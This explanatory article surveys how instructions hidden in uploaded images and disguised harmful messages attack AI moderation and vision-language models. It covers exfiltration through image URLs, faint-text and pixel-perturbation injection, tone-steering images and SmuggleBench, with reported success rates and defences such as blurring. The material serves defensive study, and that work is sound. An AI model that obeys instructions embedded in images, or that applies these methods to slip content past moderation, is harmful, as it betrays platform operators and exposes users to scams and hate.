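# Hidden instructions in user-uploaded images: risks to content moderation, online shops and business platforms

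## How a platform's AI reads an uploaded picture

Social networks, online shops and business software accept pictures from strangers and increasingly use AI models to examine them. A social network uses a model to check whether posts break its rules, a marketplace uses one to review listings and advertisements, and an assistant uses one to answer users' questions about photographs. Newer systems mostly use vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in text. A moderation model is any model, whatever its design, that decides whether uploaded content breaks a platform's rules.

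Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. Such text is a hidden instruction when a picture contains it in a form people are unlikely to notice. By October 2023, researchers had publicly demonstrated this effect on a major commercial system. Pictures can also make a model fail without giving it instructions. Small, calculated changes to the pixels can make it misidentify an object, and it can miss a banned message that people can easily see.

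What an attacker gains from hiding instructions in a picture depends on which filters the picture passes through before reaching the model, what text the model receives with it, and what the platform's software does with the model's answer.

### From upload to the first filters

When someone posts a photograph to a social network, the platform's servers typically decode the file and save new copies in a standard format and several sizes. This re-encoding removes some fine detail and often the metadata, which records the date, place and camera. The servers then compute a fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone recompresses or slightly alters the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of pictures the platform has already banned. This matching is fast and takes little computing power, but it cannot help the platform judge a new picture.

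New pictures go to classifiers, smaller models that score a picture against a fixed list of categories. Most platforms keep this stage secret, but Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation log. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited 10.6 million of its labels from 2025. On Bluesky, a commercial service called Hive scores pictures from 0 to 1 in about a hundred visual categories, and a rule program turns some of those scores into labels when they pass fixed thresholds. The median delay between a post and its "porn" label was 5.5 seconds, compared with 8.4 days for "rude", a label that staff apply by hand.

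The audit also gives an idea of how much such a system misses when nobody is attacking it. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them. Only 10 of the 27 involved kinds of harm that software handles, and the 6 labelled posts were among those. These numbers are too small to give precise rates, but a second test pointed to the causes. Among unlabelled pictures that closely resembled labelled ones, the researchers found 36 that were unsafe. In 22 cases a relevant score was below its threshold, and in the other 14 Hive had scored the picture highly in a category that no rule used. How often a moderation model misses undisguised harmful pictures is therefore useful context for any report that an attack got past it.

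Many pipelines add OCR (optical character recognition), software that turns text in a picture into machine-readable text. In *KidsNanny* (2026), a child-safety system, a classifier examines every picture in 11.7 milliseconds. A slower reasoning stage runs only if the classifier flags the picture as suspect or ambiguous, or if OCR detects text. This saves time, but a picture that looks harmless to the classifier skips the reasoning stage if OCR misses its text.

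### Two industrial systems, and a newer one

TikTok runs a cascade on the same principle, which its engineers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Filter-And-Refine*. Large platforms receive hundreds of millions of videos a day, and running a large model on each was too expensive. A "router" that needs less computation therefore compares every new video with a bank of known high-risk examples, called seed videos. It looks for similar meaning, so it catches more than copies. The router sends about 2.5% of the traffic to the large model, which takes 1.5% of the computation needed to send it everything.

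That model receives visual features from the video and a written question about one kind of violation, and it answers with a single token, Yes or No. (A token is the unit in which a language model takes in and produces text, usually a word or part of one.) The platform does not use the word itself. It takes the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, ℓ_Y and ℓ_N, and converts them into a probability:

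p(Yes) = e^ℓ_Y / (e^ℓ_Y + e^ℓ_N)

Staff can then set a threshold for each kind of violation. On F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the best version scored 61.3, against 36.8 for an older type of classifier. The same large model scored only 31.3 before training on moderation examples, so the training made it useful. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41% on average. Wang and colleagues concede that the router can miss violations. An instruction hidden in a video that the router discards also never reaches a model capable of obeying it, an effect they do not discuss.

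Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, gives its model more input. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, KuaiMod, which takes in frames from the video, its title, text extracted by OCR and speech recognition, and other users' comments. The model first describes the frames, then checks the title and extracted text for explicit violations. If the case is still unclear, it considers the comments. Finally, it assigns a category and lists its reasons. Software then takes violating videos out of promotion. KuaiMod handles about 600,000 "candidate" videos a day, but Lu and colleagues do not say what share of all uploads that is. In their live trial of content removal, the candidates were only videos that users had reported more than five times. The rate of user reports fell in that trial by 24% on one part of the platform and 19% on another.

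Running a vision-language model on every upload has since become cheaper. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's creator, in which such a model writes a description of every video on a global short-video platform. Those descriptions help a filter choose which videos go to a second model for a decision. The system replaced more than 1,000 separate models, each built for one policy, and costs about $180 per million videos, compared with over $3,000 for commercial models. In simulated production tests, the share of views going to violating videos that the system had missed fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. A platform built this way no longer has many uploads that a vision-language model never processes.

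### How a picture joins the instructions

A language model processes text as a sequence of vectors, or long lists of numbers, with one vector for each token. To handle a picture, a vision-language model has to turn it into vectors of the same kind. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind a widely used family of open models, describes the usual three parts. A vision encoder converts small patches of the picture into numerical features. A "merger" then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token with the same number of dimensions as the language model's vectors. Finally, the language model processes the visual and text tokens together.

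According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers, Claude models divide a picture into a fairly coarse grid of 28-by-28-pixel squares, each of which becomes one visual token. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-by-32-pixel squares for many of its models and counts the resulting tokens toward the same input limit as the rest of the prompt. Both companies may shrink large pictures first, so the model can receive an image visibly different from the file a person opened. Neither passes metadata to the model, so an instruction in a metadata field has no effect unless other software copies it into the prompt.

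Once they exist, the visual tokens take their place in the queue. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL puts them into the language model's context like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the later Qwen3.5. In Google's Gemma 3, a picture becomes 256 visual tokens inside the prompt, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For the captions in UNIVID, Yang and colleagues write the probability of an answer C as

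P(C) = ∏ P(Cᵢ | H_t, H_v, C_<i)

Here H_t stands for the tokens of the operator's text, H_v for the visual tokens, and C_<i for the part of the answer already written. Every word of the answer depends on all three, and the formula gives H_t no authority over H_v.

Developers try to supply that authority. Special markers can show where a picture begins and ends, and training can teach a model to give more weight to its operator's text. But the markers are only more tokens in the sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that an unusual input may disrupt. Databases solved a similar problem by accepting commands and values through separate channels, so that no customer's name can run as a command. A vision-language model has no second channel. Developers also cannot train it to ignore writing in pictures, because reading is a large part of its job. A moderation model has to read the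 threat on a poster, and an assistant has to read the prices on a menu. Qwen3-VL's developers collected 30 million samples to improve this skill.

Real moderation prompts show how operators' instructions mix with users' content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), an experiment with general-purpose models, the prompt starts with the operator's policy, continues with example decisions and ends with the user's post, including its text and pictures. The prompt for the ByteDance model that makes the decisions lists the video's region, title, uploader's nickname, speech transcript, OCR text and uploader's profile text before the operator's question. All of these fields except the region contain words that the uploader chose or could have chosen. Writing in the video reaches the model twice, in the frames and as ordinary text from the OCR software.

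In KuaiMod, picture features enter the language model through additional layers, a design called cross-attention, instead of joining the text sequence. Even this design does not keep users' words separate from the operator's, because the title, the OCR text and the users' comments still enter as text alongside the task.

### Direct and indirect injection, and the demonstrations of 2023

The word "injection" comes from older attacks on databases and came into use for language models in 2022. In direct prompt injection, the person using a model types or uploads text that overrides its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants such text in content that someone else's AI system will later read. A photograph posted to a social network and aimed at its moderation model is an indirect injection, because the uploader never talks to the model.

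GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, was an early target of injection through pictures. On 14 October 2023, soon after users gained access to it, the programmer Willison collected several demonstrations in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023). In one, Meet Patel uploaded a picture containing a clearly legible instruction and asked for a description. The model followed the instruction and did not describe the picture.

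After some private conversation with a model, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uploaded a cartoon whose speech bubbles contained an instruction. The model summarised the conversation and put the summary into the web address of an image on a server Rehberger controlled. When the chat window tried to display the image, it sent the summary to that server. In Riley Goodside's example, the picture looked like an empty white square but contained text in a shade almost identical to the background. When asked what the picture said, the model replied that it didn't know and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop.

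These demonstrations used a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they don't show how current systems behave. The demonstrators also attacked their own sessions, whereas in a real attack the victim would have to upload, or an automated system would have to fetch, a picture that the attacker made. The distinction between a fault in the model and a fault in the software around it has stayed more relevant. Rehberger's result needed both a model that obeyed the cartoon and a chat window that loaded images from any outside server. He had reported the image-loading problem to OpenAI that April, and Willison was surprised to find it still unfixed. A company can fix that kind of problem with ordinary engineering. The model's obedience was harder to fix, because a useful model has to follow instructions, and Willison called telling good ones from bad "currently intractable".

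### What goes wrong, and what the attacker wants

A model can fail in three ways when it reads a picture. It can obey text in the picture, perceive the wrong thing, or miss what people see. An adversarial perturbation, a set of small calculated changes to the pixels, causes the second failure when it makes the model report an object that is not there, while the picture looks nearly the same to people. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, call the third failure smuggling and distinguish it from perturbations and from attacks that push a model into producing harmful output. Smuggled content is a harmful message that people can read in a picture but a moderation model misses. According to the paper, the miss can happen in perception, when the model never extracts the words, or in reasoning, when it reads them but does not understand them.

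Having the model transcribe and describe the picture before it gives a verdict helps to tell the failures apart. If the transcript contains an instruction and the answer carries it out, the model obeyed it. If the model confidently describes something that isn't there, it probably misperceived the picture. If the description is accurate but leaves out a message that any person would notice, the model missed it. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For example, a model that treats a false label on a product as true has been deceived, but it has not followed an instruction.

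Attackers can exploit these failures for different purposes. Some want to change a verdict, so that a model approves an advertisement, prefers one product or condemns a rival's listing. Others want to pass a filter, which requires less because the model only has to avoid raising an alarm. Extracting data requires the most, because the model must have private information in its context and a way to send it out, such as an image address or a tool. An agent, an AI system that can act through tools by sending email, clicking or buying, may have both. TikTok's cascade model, as its engineers describe it, has neither. It returns a number, so an instruction in a video could at most change that number.

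### Two rates

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For Li and colleagues an attempt is one picture with a harmful message, and it succeeds if the model's verdict is "safe". With N pictures and verdicts yᵢ, the rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = safe]

where the bracket counts 1 for a "safe" verdict and 0 for any other. A study of agents might instead count only the runs in which the agent completed a purchase or sent a message. Rates of 40% from two such studies would have little in common beyond the number.

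Comparing filters requires both their catch rate and their false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items they wrongly flag. On Kuaishou's test set of 1,000 videos, KuaiMod caught 84.6% of the 422 violating videos and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the 578 harmless ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model not specially trained for the task, caught 83.2% of the violating videos when it sorted the videos into the same detailed categories, but wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

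The error rate would probably be higher than 1.9% on ordinary uploads, which are messier than the harmless test videos. Those came from a queue that staff had already reviewed for quality, and Lu and colleagues kept only the ones that no user had reported and hardly anyone had disliked. Even at 1.9%, a platform receiving a million harmless videos a day would wrongly flag 19,000 of them.

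## Instructions written into ordinary photographs

The demonstrations of 2023 were single examples, mostly with text that anyone could see. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an instruction works when it has to blend into an everyday photograph. Three of the paper's five authors work at ByteDance. The team took photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, wrote an instruction into each one and sent it to GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that has long since been replaced. The model received no question or operator's prompt with the picture, and would normally describe the scene. An attempt succeeded if the model instead produced a fixed output that the researchers had chosen and that was unrelated to the photograph.

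The team first compared 12 phrasings of the instruction in brightly coloured letters, with success rates from 73% to 100%. They then kept the eight best phrasings and the bright colour but shrank the letters. At the smallest size none of 800 attempts succeeded, and at the largest of the five reduced sizes 303 did (38%). The phrasings were the same, so most of the drop probably came from the model failing to read the text. With eight phrasings and five runs per picture, 800 attempts would cover only about 20 photographs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

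The paper's headline figure of 64% "under stealth constraints" comes from a third set of tests, in which the letters were close in colour to the background. Blending the text into the photograph pixel by pixel hid it well, but the model followed the instructions at most 10% of the time. The success rate reached 25% when each letter's colour matched the patch behind it, and 41% when the whole text had a single colour similar to its surroundings. Changing only the wording raised that to 64%. When the text was no lighter than the background, the same wording worked 18% of the time.

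The tests used colour to hide the text. The paper's formal definition requires a change that is nearly invisible to the human eye, but Nagaraja and colleagues report no test in which people looked for the text. The 64% is therefore a success rate for low-contrast writing, some of which an attentive person might notice. The results also show that attackers have to make the text more visible for the model to read it reliably, which gives people and OCR software a better chance of finding it.

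### Faint text combined with altered pixels

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that trade-off by adding an adversarial perturbation to the faint text. Their paper, *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (revised August 2026), also covers newer models than GPT-4 Turbo.

The team had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models, so they used openly available encoders as stand-ins. These encoders turn pictures and sentences into vectors, which are similar when a picture and a sentence have similar meanings. The method first writes a target sentence faintly across the picture. It then adjusts the pixels to bring the picture's vector closer to the vector of the sentence and to that of an image showing the sentence in plain letters. A fixed limit on how far any pixel may change keeps the alterations faint. If a commercial model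 has learned similar visual features, it will tend to detect the sentence too.

In a test on 100 pictures, the models had to write captions, and the attack aimed to make them produce the target sentence. It succeeded on 74% of pictures with GPT-4o, 53% with GPT-5 and 81% with Gemini 2.5, but only 7% with Claude 4.5. On a larger set of 1,000 pictures, it succeeded on 65% with GPT-4o, 54% with GPT-5 and 73% with Gemini 2.5. Without the faint text, success on GPT-4o in the 100-picture test fell from 74% to 54%. The faint text alone had little effect unless the prompt directed the model to text in the picture. Many moderation prompts do this because the model is supposed to find banned words.

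These rates depend on a generous definition of success. Another language model scored each caption's similarity to the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's average score over all 100 captions was 0.339. Even if every failed caption scored zero, the 74 successful ones averaged at most 0.339 / 0.74 = 0.46, so many of them resembled the target only in part.

Ding and colleagues also used a looser criterion, which accepted a caption that only described the picture as displaying the sentence. A model that writes such a caption has read the hidden text but has not obeyed it. In a moderation system, the caption could help the platform by revealing the hidden text to the next person or system that reads it.

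In a second test, which was stricter in practice, the models answered questions about 100 other pictures, and the attackers tried to make them give the same wrong answer every time. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o, 58% against GPT-5, 79% against Gemini 2.5 and 2% against Claude 4.5. Here the average similarity for GPT-4o was 0.82, so nearly all the successful attacks on it produced answers close to the target.

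### Changing the tone of an answer

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes an attack in which a user asks about a picture and gets a relevant answer with a slant that the attacker chose. The answer might be unduly positive, lean towards a political party or include an advertisement. This is harder to notice than a fixed sentence that ignores the user's question.

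Zhang and colleagues' pictures contain no writing. The older open models they attacked could not read even black text on a white background, so written instructions had no effect. They instead looked for pixel changes that would make the picture's visual tokens act like an instruction while still conveying what the picture shows. For each of 15 pictures, they generated 100 questions and had ChatGPT answer them with the desired slant. They used 40% of the questions to adjust the pixels until the target model gave similar answers, then tested the result on the remaining 60%.

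On MiniGPT-4, one of the three main targets, the picture raised the share of positive answers from 18% to 44%, while typing the instruction openly raised it to 61%. For advertising, the picture worked better than the typed instruction (51% against 36%). But on another model, LLaVA, the share of negative answers rose only from 3% to 5%. Across the three models, about 96% of the answers were still relevant to the question and the picture, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

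The attack did not carry over to the one commercial model in the study. GPT-4o gave positive answers to 28% of questions about unaltered pictures and 23% of questions about altered ones, and the share of negative answers hardly changed. Ordinary JPEG compression also removed most of the effect on MiniGPT-4, reducing positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered pictures. Many platforms already compress uploads, but attackers can plan for this. A version with a visible patch still produced 52% positive answers after compression.

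### What the Cisco experiments measured

Written instructions need to stay legible, and two papers from the network-equipment company Cisco examine how much legibility matters. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests from a public test set as black text on a white picture, each in 12 font sizes. They told four models to follow the instructions in the picture and counted a success when the model gave useful help with the request. This differs from an indirect injection, because the person asking is the attacker and nothing in the picture is hidden, but it allows a clean comparison of the same words in different visual forms.

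| Model | Smallest text in a picture | Most effective size in a picture | Same request typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Success rose steeply over the smallest sizes and then levelled off. For GPT-4o and Claude, a request was much less effective in a picture than when typed, but the difference was smaller for the other two models.

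The researchers then asked whether a separate, cheap model could predict these results. They used embedding models, which work like the encoders in Ding and colleagues' attack and turn text or a picture into a vector called an embedding. If I is the embedding of the picture and T the embedding of the words in it, the distance between them is

d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so d depends on the angle θ between the two:

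d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A small distance means that the embedding model represents the picture and the words similarly. For one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.27 at the smallest font size to 1.09 at the largest, so cos θ rose from about 0.20 to 0.41.

Balakrishnan and colleagues correlated distance with success for each of the four target models, using two embedding models. The eight correlation coefficients ran from r = −0.71 to r = −0.93, meaning that success rose as distance fell. The likely explanation is that tiny text is hard for both the embedding model and the target model to read. The results for blur and rotation fit this explanation. Heavy blur increased the distance and cut Claude's rate from 18% to 0.7%, while moderate blur cut it only to 15%.

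The correlations are strong, but they show only which renderings of a text work best, not which texts are dangerous. Each correlation rests on 12 points, one for each font size, and every point is an average over the same 1,000 requests. When the team grouped the requests by the technique used to write them, the group with the smallest average distance, 1.07, never succeeded as pictures against GPT-4o, while another group with an average of 1.12 succeeded 38% of the time.

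Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested whether reducing the distance between a picture's embedding and that of its text would itself make attacks succeed. They chose 50 requests that had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded pictures, then perturbed the pictures to reduce this distance. With heavily blurred pictures, the attack success rate on Claude rose from 0 to 28%. With tiny text, GPT-4o failed to read 10 pictures, down from 35, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. On Mistral, with pictures that combined blur, noise and low contrast, the success rate fell from 86% to 74% as refusals increased. An attack thus succeeds only if the model can read the text and then complies. Reducing the distance mainly helps the model read the text, though in some cases it also reduced refusals.

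Cisco wanted an inexpensive way to predict, independently of any particular model, whether a model will read a picture of text as the intended words. A platform could use it to test its own pipeline. Staff could pass sample texts through the usual resizing and compression and measure which ones stay close to the original words, without querying an expensive model each time.

Screening real uploads this way is harder. The formula requires T, the embedding of the hidden words, and a platform does not know those words until OCR extracts them. The platform could instead compare uploads with a stored list of typical injected instructions, but neither Cisco paper tests such a detector. A low distance alone would not be suspicious either, because a clear photograph of a menu is also close to its own text.

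### From a changed description to a changed verdict

Nagaraja and colleagues name content moderation among the applications at risk but did not test a moderation system. Unlike the model they tested, a moderation model has a task that competes with the hidden instruction. The platform's software also usually accepts only certain answers, so it could treat an irrelevant sentence from the model as an error and send the picture to a person.

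TikTok's cascade, which uses only the raw scores ℓ_Y and ℓ_N for Yes and No, shows how different the attacker's problem can be. If τ is the probability above which the platform acts, a violating video escapes only when

ℓ_Y − ℓ_N < ln(τ / (1 − τ))

If τ is 0.5 and the model gives a video a 90% probability of breaking the rules, the difference between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. A hidden instruction would have to eliminate all of that difference to change the decision. A caption experiment doesn't measure how far an instruction moves it. Training on moderation examples might also make the model more or less resistant than a general model.

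Some pipelines are closer to the caption tests. ByteDance's UNIVID uses written descriptions to help select videos for a decision, so an instruction that produced a bland description could keep a video from reaching the second model without directly changing a verdict. The tone-steering pictures suggest a similar route, since a description can stay on topic and still play down what matters. No experiment in these papers tested either route.

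The closest test on moderation is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Two open vision-language models rated the safety of 750 unsafe pictures from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, using five scoring methods. One attack laid translucent text describing a harmless scene over each picture. Average scores changed by between −6.2 and +3.7 points, with no consistent direction. The overlay also had almost no effect on PerspectiveVision, a model trained specifically to judge image safety. Adversarial perturbations, however, raised that model's average score from 27 to 61.

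This is mildly reassuring about false captions, but the study did not test injection, because the overlaid text described a scene rather than instructing the model. The study also reports average scores, whereas a platform needs to know how many pictures crossed its threshold.

Written feedback can change a language model's moderation verdict on text posts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had language models judge whether posts were hateful, then gave them fabricated feedback from a supposed human reviewer who argued for the opposite verdict. On one collection of posts, the most effective feedback reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 56% on hateful posts and from 90% to 71% on harmless ones, so an attacker could also use false feedback to get someone else's harmless post removed. However, the feedback came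 through a channel meant for reviewers, which a moderation model is expected to consider. Text in an uploaded picture has no such standing, and the study did not test how much it would influence a verdict.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) is a study of models that score submitted scientific papers. In that study, injected prompts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 80% of the time, the highest rate among the models tested, and altered figures alone could also mislead some AI reviewers. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, however, Claude 4.5 was the most resistant model by a wide margin. The tasks and attacks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a moderation model because it did well on one kind of injection.

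No published study has come to light that puts hidden instructions into pictures and counts how often a moderation model changes its verdict. Platforms may have run such tests privately. A useful public one would start with violating pictures that the model correctly flags, and make two copies of each. One copy would carry an instruction, and the other harmless text of the same size and contrast. Both would go through the platform's usual compression and resizing, and the model would judge them with its real prompt and thresholds. The effect of the instruction is then

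effect = (share approved with the instruction) − (share approved with harmless text)

Subtracting the second share matters because any added writing can change a verdict by covering part of the picture or distracting the model, without the model following an instruction. The same comparison on harmless pictures, counting removals instead of approvals, would measure the opposite attack, in which someone tries to get a harmless picture taken down.

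## Harmful messages that people can read and moderation models miss

Smuggled content is a message that the uploader wants people to read and the moderation model to miss, which is the opposite of a hidden instruction's aim. The message might be a slur, a threat or the address of a scam site, and it does harm when users read the post.

A model that struggles to read faint or distorted text is hard to attack with hidden instructions, but it also misses harmful messages that people can read. A platform that improves its model's reading to catch these messages may also make hidden instructions more effective.

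### Failing to read and failing to understand

Li and colleagues built a test set called SmuggleBench to measure how often models miss smuggled content and at which step they fail. They started from roughly a million web pictures, used software to group similar ones, and had experts identify the ways people disguise messages. Of the 1,700 pictures in the final set, 1,100 came from the web and the team generated the other 600. Three annotators checked each picture, and it stayed in the set only if at least two agreed on the message. This check shows that people can read the messages, but annotators who are looking for text may find some that a user scrolling past would not notice.

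In 1,400 of the pictures, the disguise obstructs reading, for example because the shapes in a landscape form the letters. The other 300 leave the words legible but obscure their meaning, as when the first letters of a poem's lines spell a threat. Each model first had to transcribe any text it found and then judge the picture safe or unsafe. This gives a second measure alongside the attack success rate, the text extraction rate:

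TER = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ]

Here Cᵢ is the set of characters in the harmful message and Tᵢ the set of characters in the model's answer. A picture counts as read if the answer contains every character of the message.

| Model | Reading obstructed: judged safe | Reading obstructed: text extracted | Meaning obscured: judged safe | Meaning obscured: text extracted | All: judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
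| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (largest) | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

A Qwen3-VL model about thirty times smaller than the largest one passed 91.9% of the pictures, so size gave little protection.

When the disguise made the text hard to read, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted it from less than a quarter of the pictures, so it must have called more than 60% of the pictures safe without reading the message. When the disguise obscured the meaning, the model extracted the text from 64.2% of the pictures and called 83.7% safe. It therefore transcribed the message and still called the picture safe in at least 47.9% of cases (64.2 + 83.7 − 100).

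That last figure may be too high, because the extraction rate ignores the order of the characters. A long English transcript can contain all the letters of a short word by chance. This matters most for pictures that hide a message among a lot of other text, and less for Chinese, which has thousands of characters.

SmuggleBench also doesn't test the same messages in plain view, so it is unclear why GPT-5 approved almost everything, including messages it had transcribed. The disguise may have caused this, or GPT-5 may have judged many of the messages acceptable under the prompt's one-line policy, which named hate speech, pornography, violence and malicious links.

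### Hateful messages with a plain-view comparison

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, a paper at the computer-vision conference ICCV, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to hide 62 hateful messages, 23 written and 39 symbolic, in 30 kinds of harmless scene. Three annotators from the team found a recognisable message in 1,571 of the 1,860 resulting pictures. The researchers then compared how six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models performed on these pictures, on the undisguised messages, and on similar scenes containing harmless digits.

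| Model | Written hate, plain | Written hate, in a scene | Symbols, plain | Symbols, in a scene | Harmless digits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open classifier) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1% |

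Gemini 2 recognised most of the messages in plain view but almost none of those disguised in scenes, so the disguise clearly caused the failure. OpenAI's service missed nearly all of them either way, so an attacker would gain little by disguising them. GPT-4o caught every plain message and only 2% to 3% of the disguised ones, but its perfect score on the plain messages was guaranteed because the team had used GPT-4o to discard messages it did not classify as hateful.

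Q16 had the best results of any classifier. The best vision-language model, LLaVA-Next, caught 10.2% of the written messages and 9.0% of the symbols when its prompt guided it through the task step by step. But Q16 also flagged 17% of the harmless digit pictures and LLaVA-Next flagged 9%, so neither model's results are good evidence that it recognized the harmful content. Both seem to have been reacting largely to how such scenes look.

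The annotators noticed the message at once in 1,031 of the pictures, but needed an aid such as blurring or shrinking the picture to see it in the other 540. The models did only slightly better on the 1,031 easier pictures, where Gemini 2 caught 7.2% of the written messages and 5.4% of the symbols. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to name what was hidden in a scene, none identified more than 9.5% of the digits. Digits have no offensive meaning to miss, so the models were failing to read the hidden characters.

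### Newer models

Li and colleagues also tested more than two dozen models on a tenth of SmuggleBench. Claude Opus 4.5 did best but still let through 82.4% of the pictures, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 83.2%. Grok 4 let through 87.9%. Some disguises had only seven pictures in this smaller set, so the models' ranking means little. All four Qwen3-VL versions that reason at length before answering let through more pictures than their ordinary counterparts.

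Tests on the models of late 2026 measure whether they can read the hidden text, but not what moderation decision they reach. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation pipeline. People could read text in the pictures' broad shapes by squinting or stepping back, while the reviewing model reported no text. The researchers saw web domains, contact details and slogans disguised this way in the pipeline's traffic, which is the most direct evidence that uploaders use the method. Because the collection contains only such pictures, it doesn't show how common they are.

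Six people scored 98.6 out of 100 for how closely their transcriptions matched the correct text. The largest Qwen3-VL scored 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The correct transcriptions also include ordinary visible writing, so some of the models' points may come from text that wasn't disguised.

For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 test pictures in which thin outlines spell one harmless phrase and soft shading spells another in the same place. Ten people read the shaded phrase correctly 96.3% of the time. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read it correctly at most 1% of the time, even when the prompt explained where it was and how to look for it. When the researchers reduced the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the same models read the shaded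 phrase correctly 94% to 100% of the time.

### Why the words get lost

The models can evidently recognise the letters once the fine detail is gone. Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, using the moderation pictures. Blurring the pictures while keeping the number of visual tokens at 64 raised the reading score from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. Fine texture therefore seems to mask the larger shapes, although the number of tokens may also play a part.

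They then trained a simple classifier on features from the model's vision encoder to separate generated pictures with hidden text from matching ones without it. It scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distinguishing between ten Chinese characters was harder, and the best score was 0.72. The encoder thus detects hidden text without clearly representing what it says. A platform might use this signal to send suspicious pictures to a human reviewer even when no model can read them, but the result comes from one image generator and may not carry over to real uploads.

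Qu and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train encoders. CLIP, the encoder behind several of the models they tested, learned from 400 million web pictures and their captions, which usually describe the most obvious subject. CLIP's features for pictures of the same scene clustered together, whatever message the pictures contained.

### Blurring and shrinking as a defence

If fine detail is the obstacle, a platform could remove it before the model processes the picture, which worked well in early tests. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested 11 models on 56 pictures with hidden words and 56 with hidden objects. No model got more than 5.4% of either kind right when asked directly, but all exceeded 90% on both after the team shrank the pictures. Qu and colleagues found that blurring a picture and then spreading out its contrast raised GPT-4o's catch rate from 3% to 70% and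 Q16's from 21% to 82%.

Later work suggests that shrinking images is less dependable. When Peng and colleagues showed newer models the hidden-word images from *SemVink* at an eighth of their original width and height, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 5.4% to only 33.9%, and GPT-6 Astra from 1.8% to 12.5%. The two teams used different sizes, which may explain part of the difference in their results. On the pictures from the moderation pipeline, the same reduction raised Gemini's score from 18.2 to 27.9 but left the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra unchanged.

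A filter can also cause false alarms, which a catch rate doesn't measure. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Random guessing scores 50%. Single filters reached at most about 60% on the *Hate in Plain Sight* pictures, because those that exposed more hateful messages also caused more false alarms.

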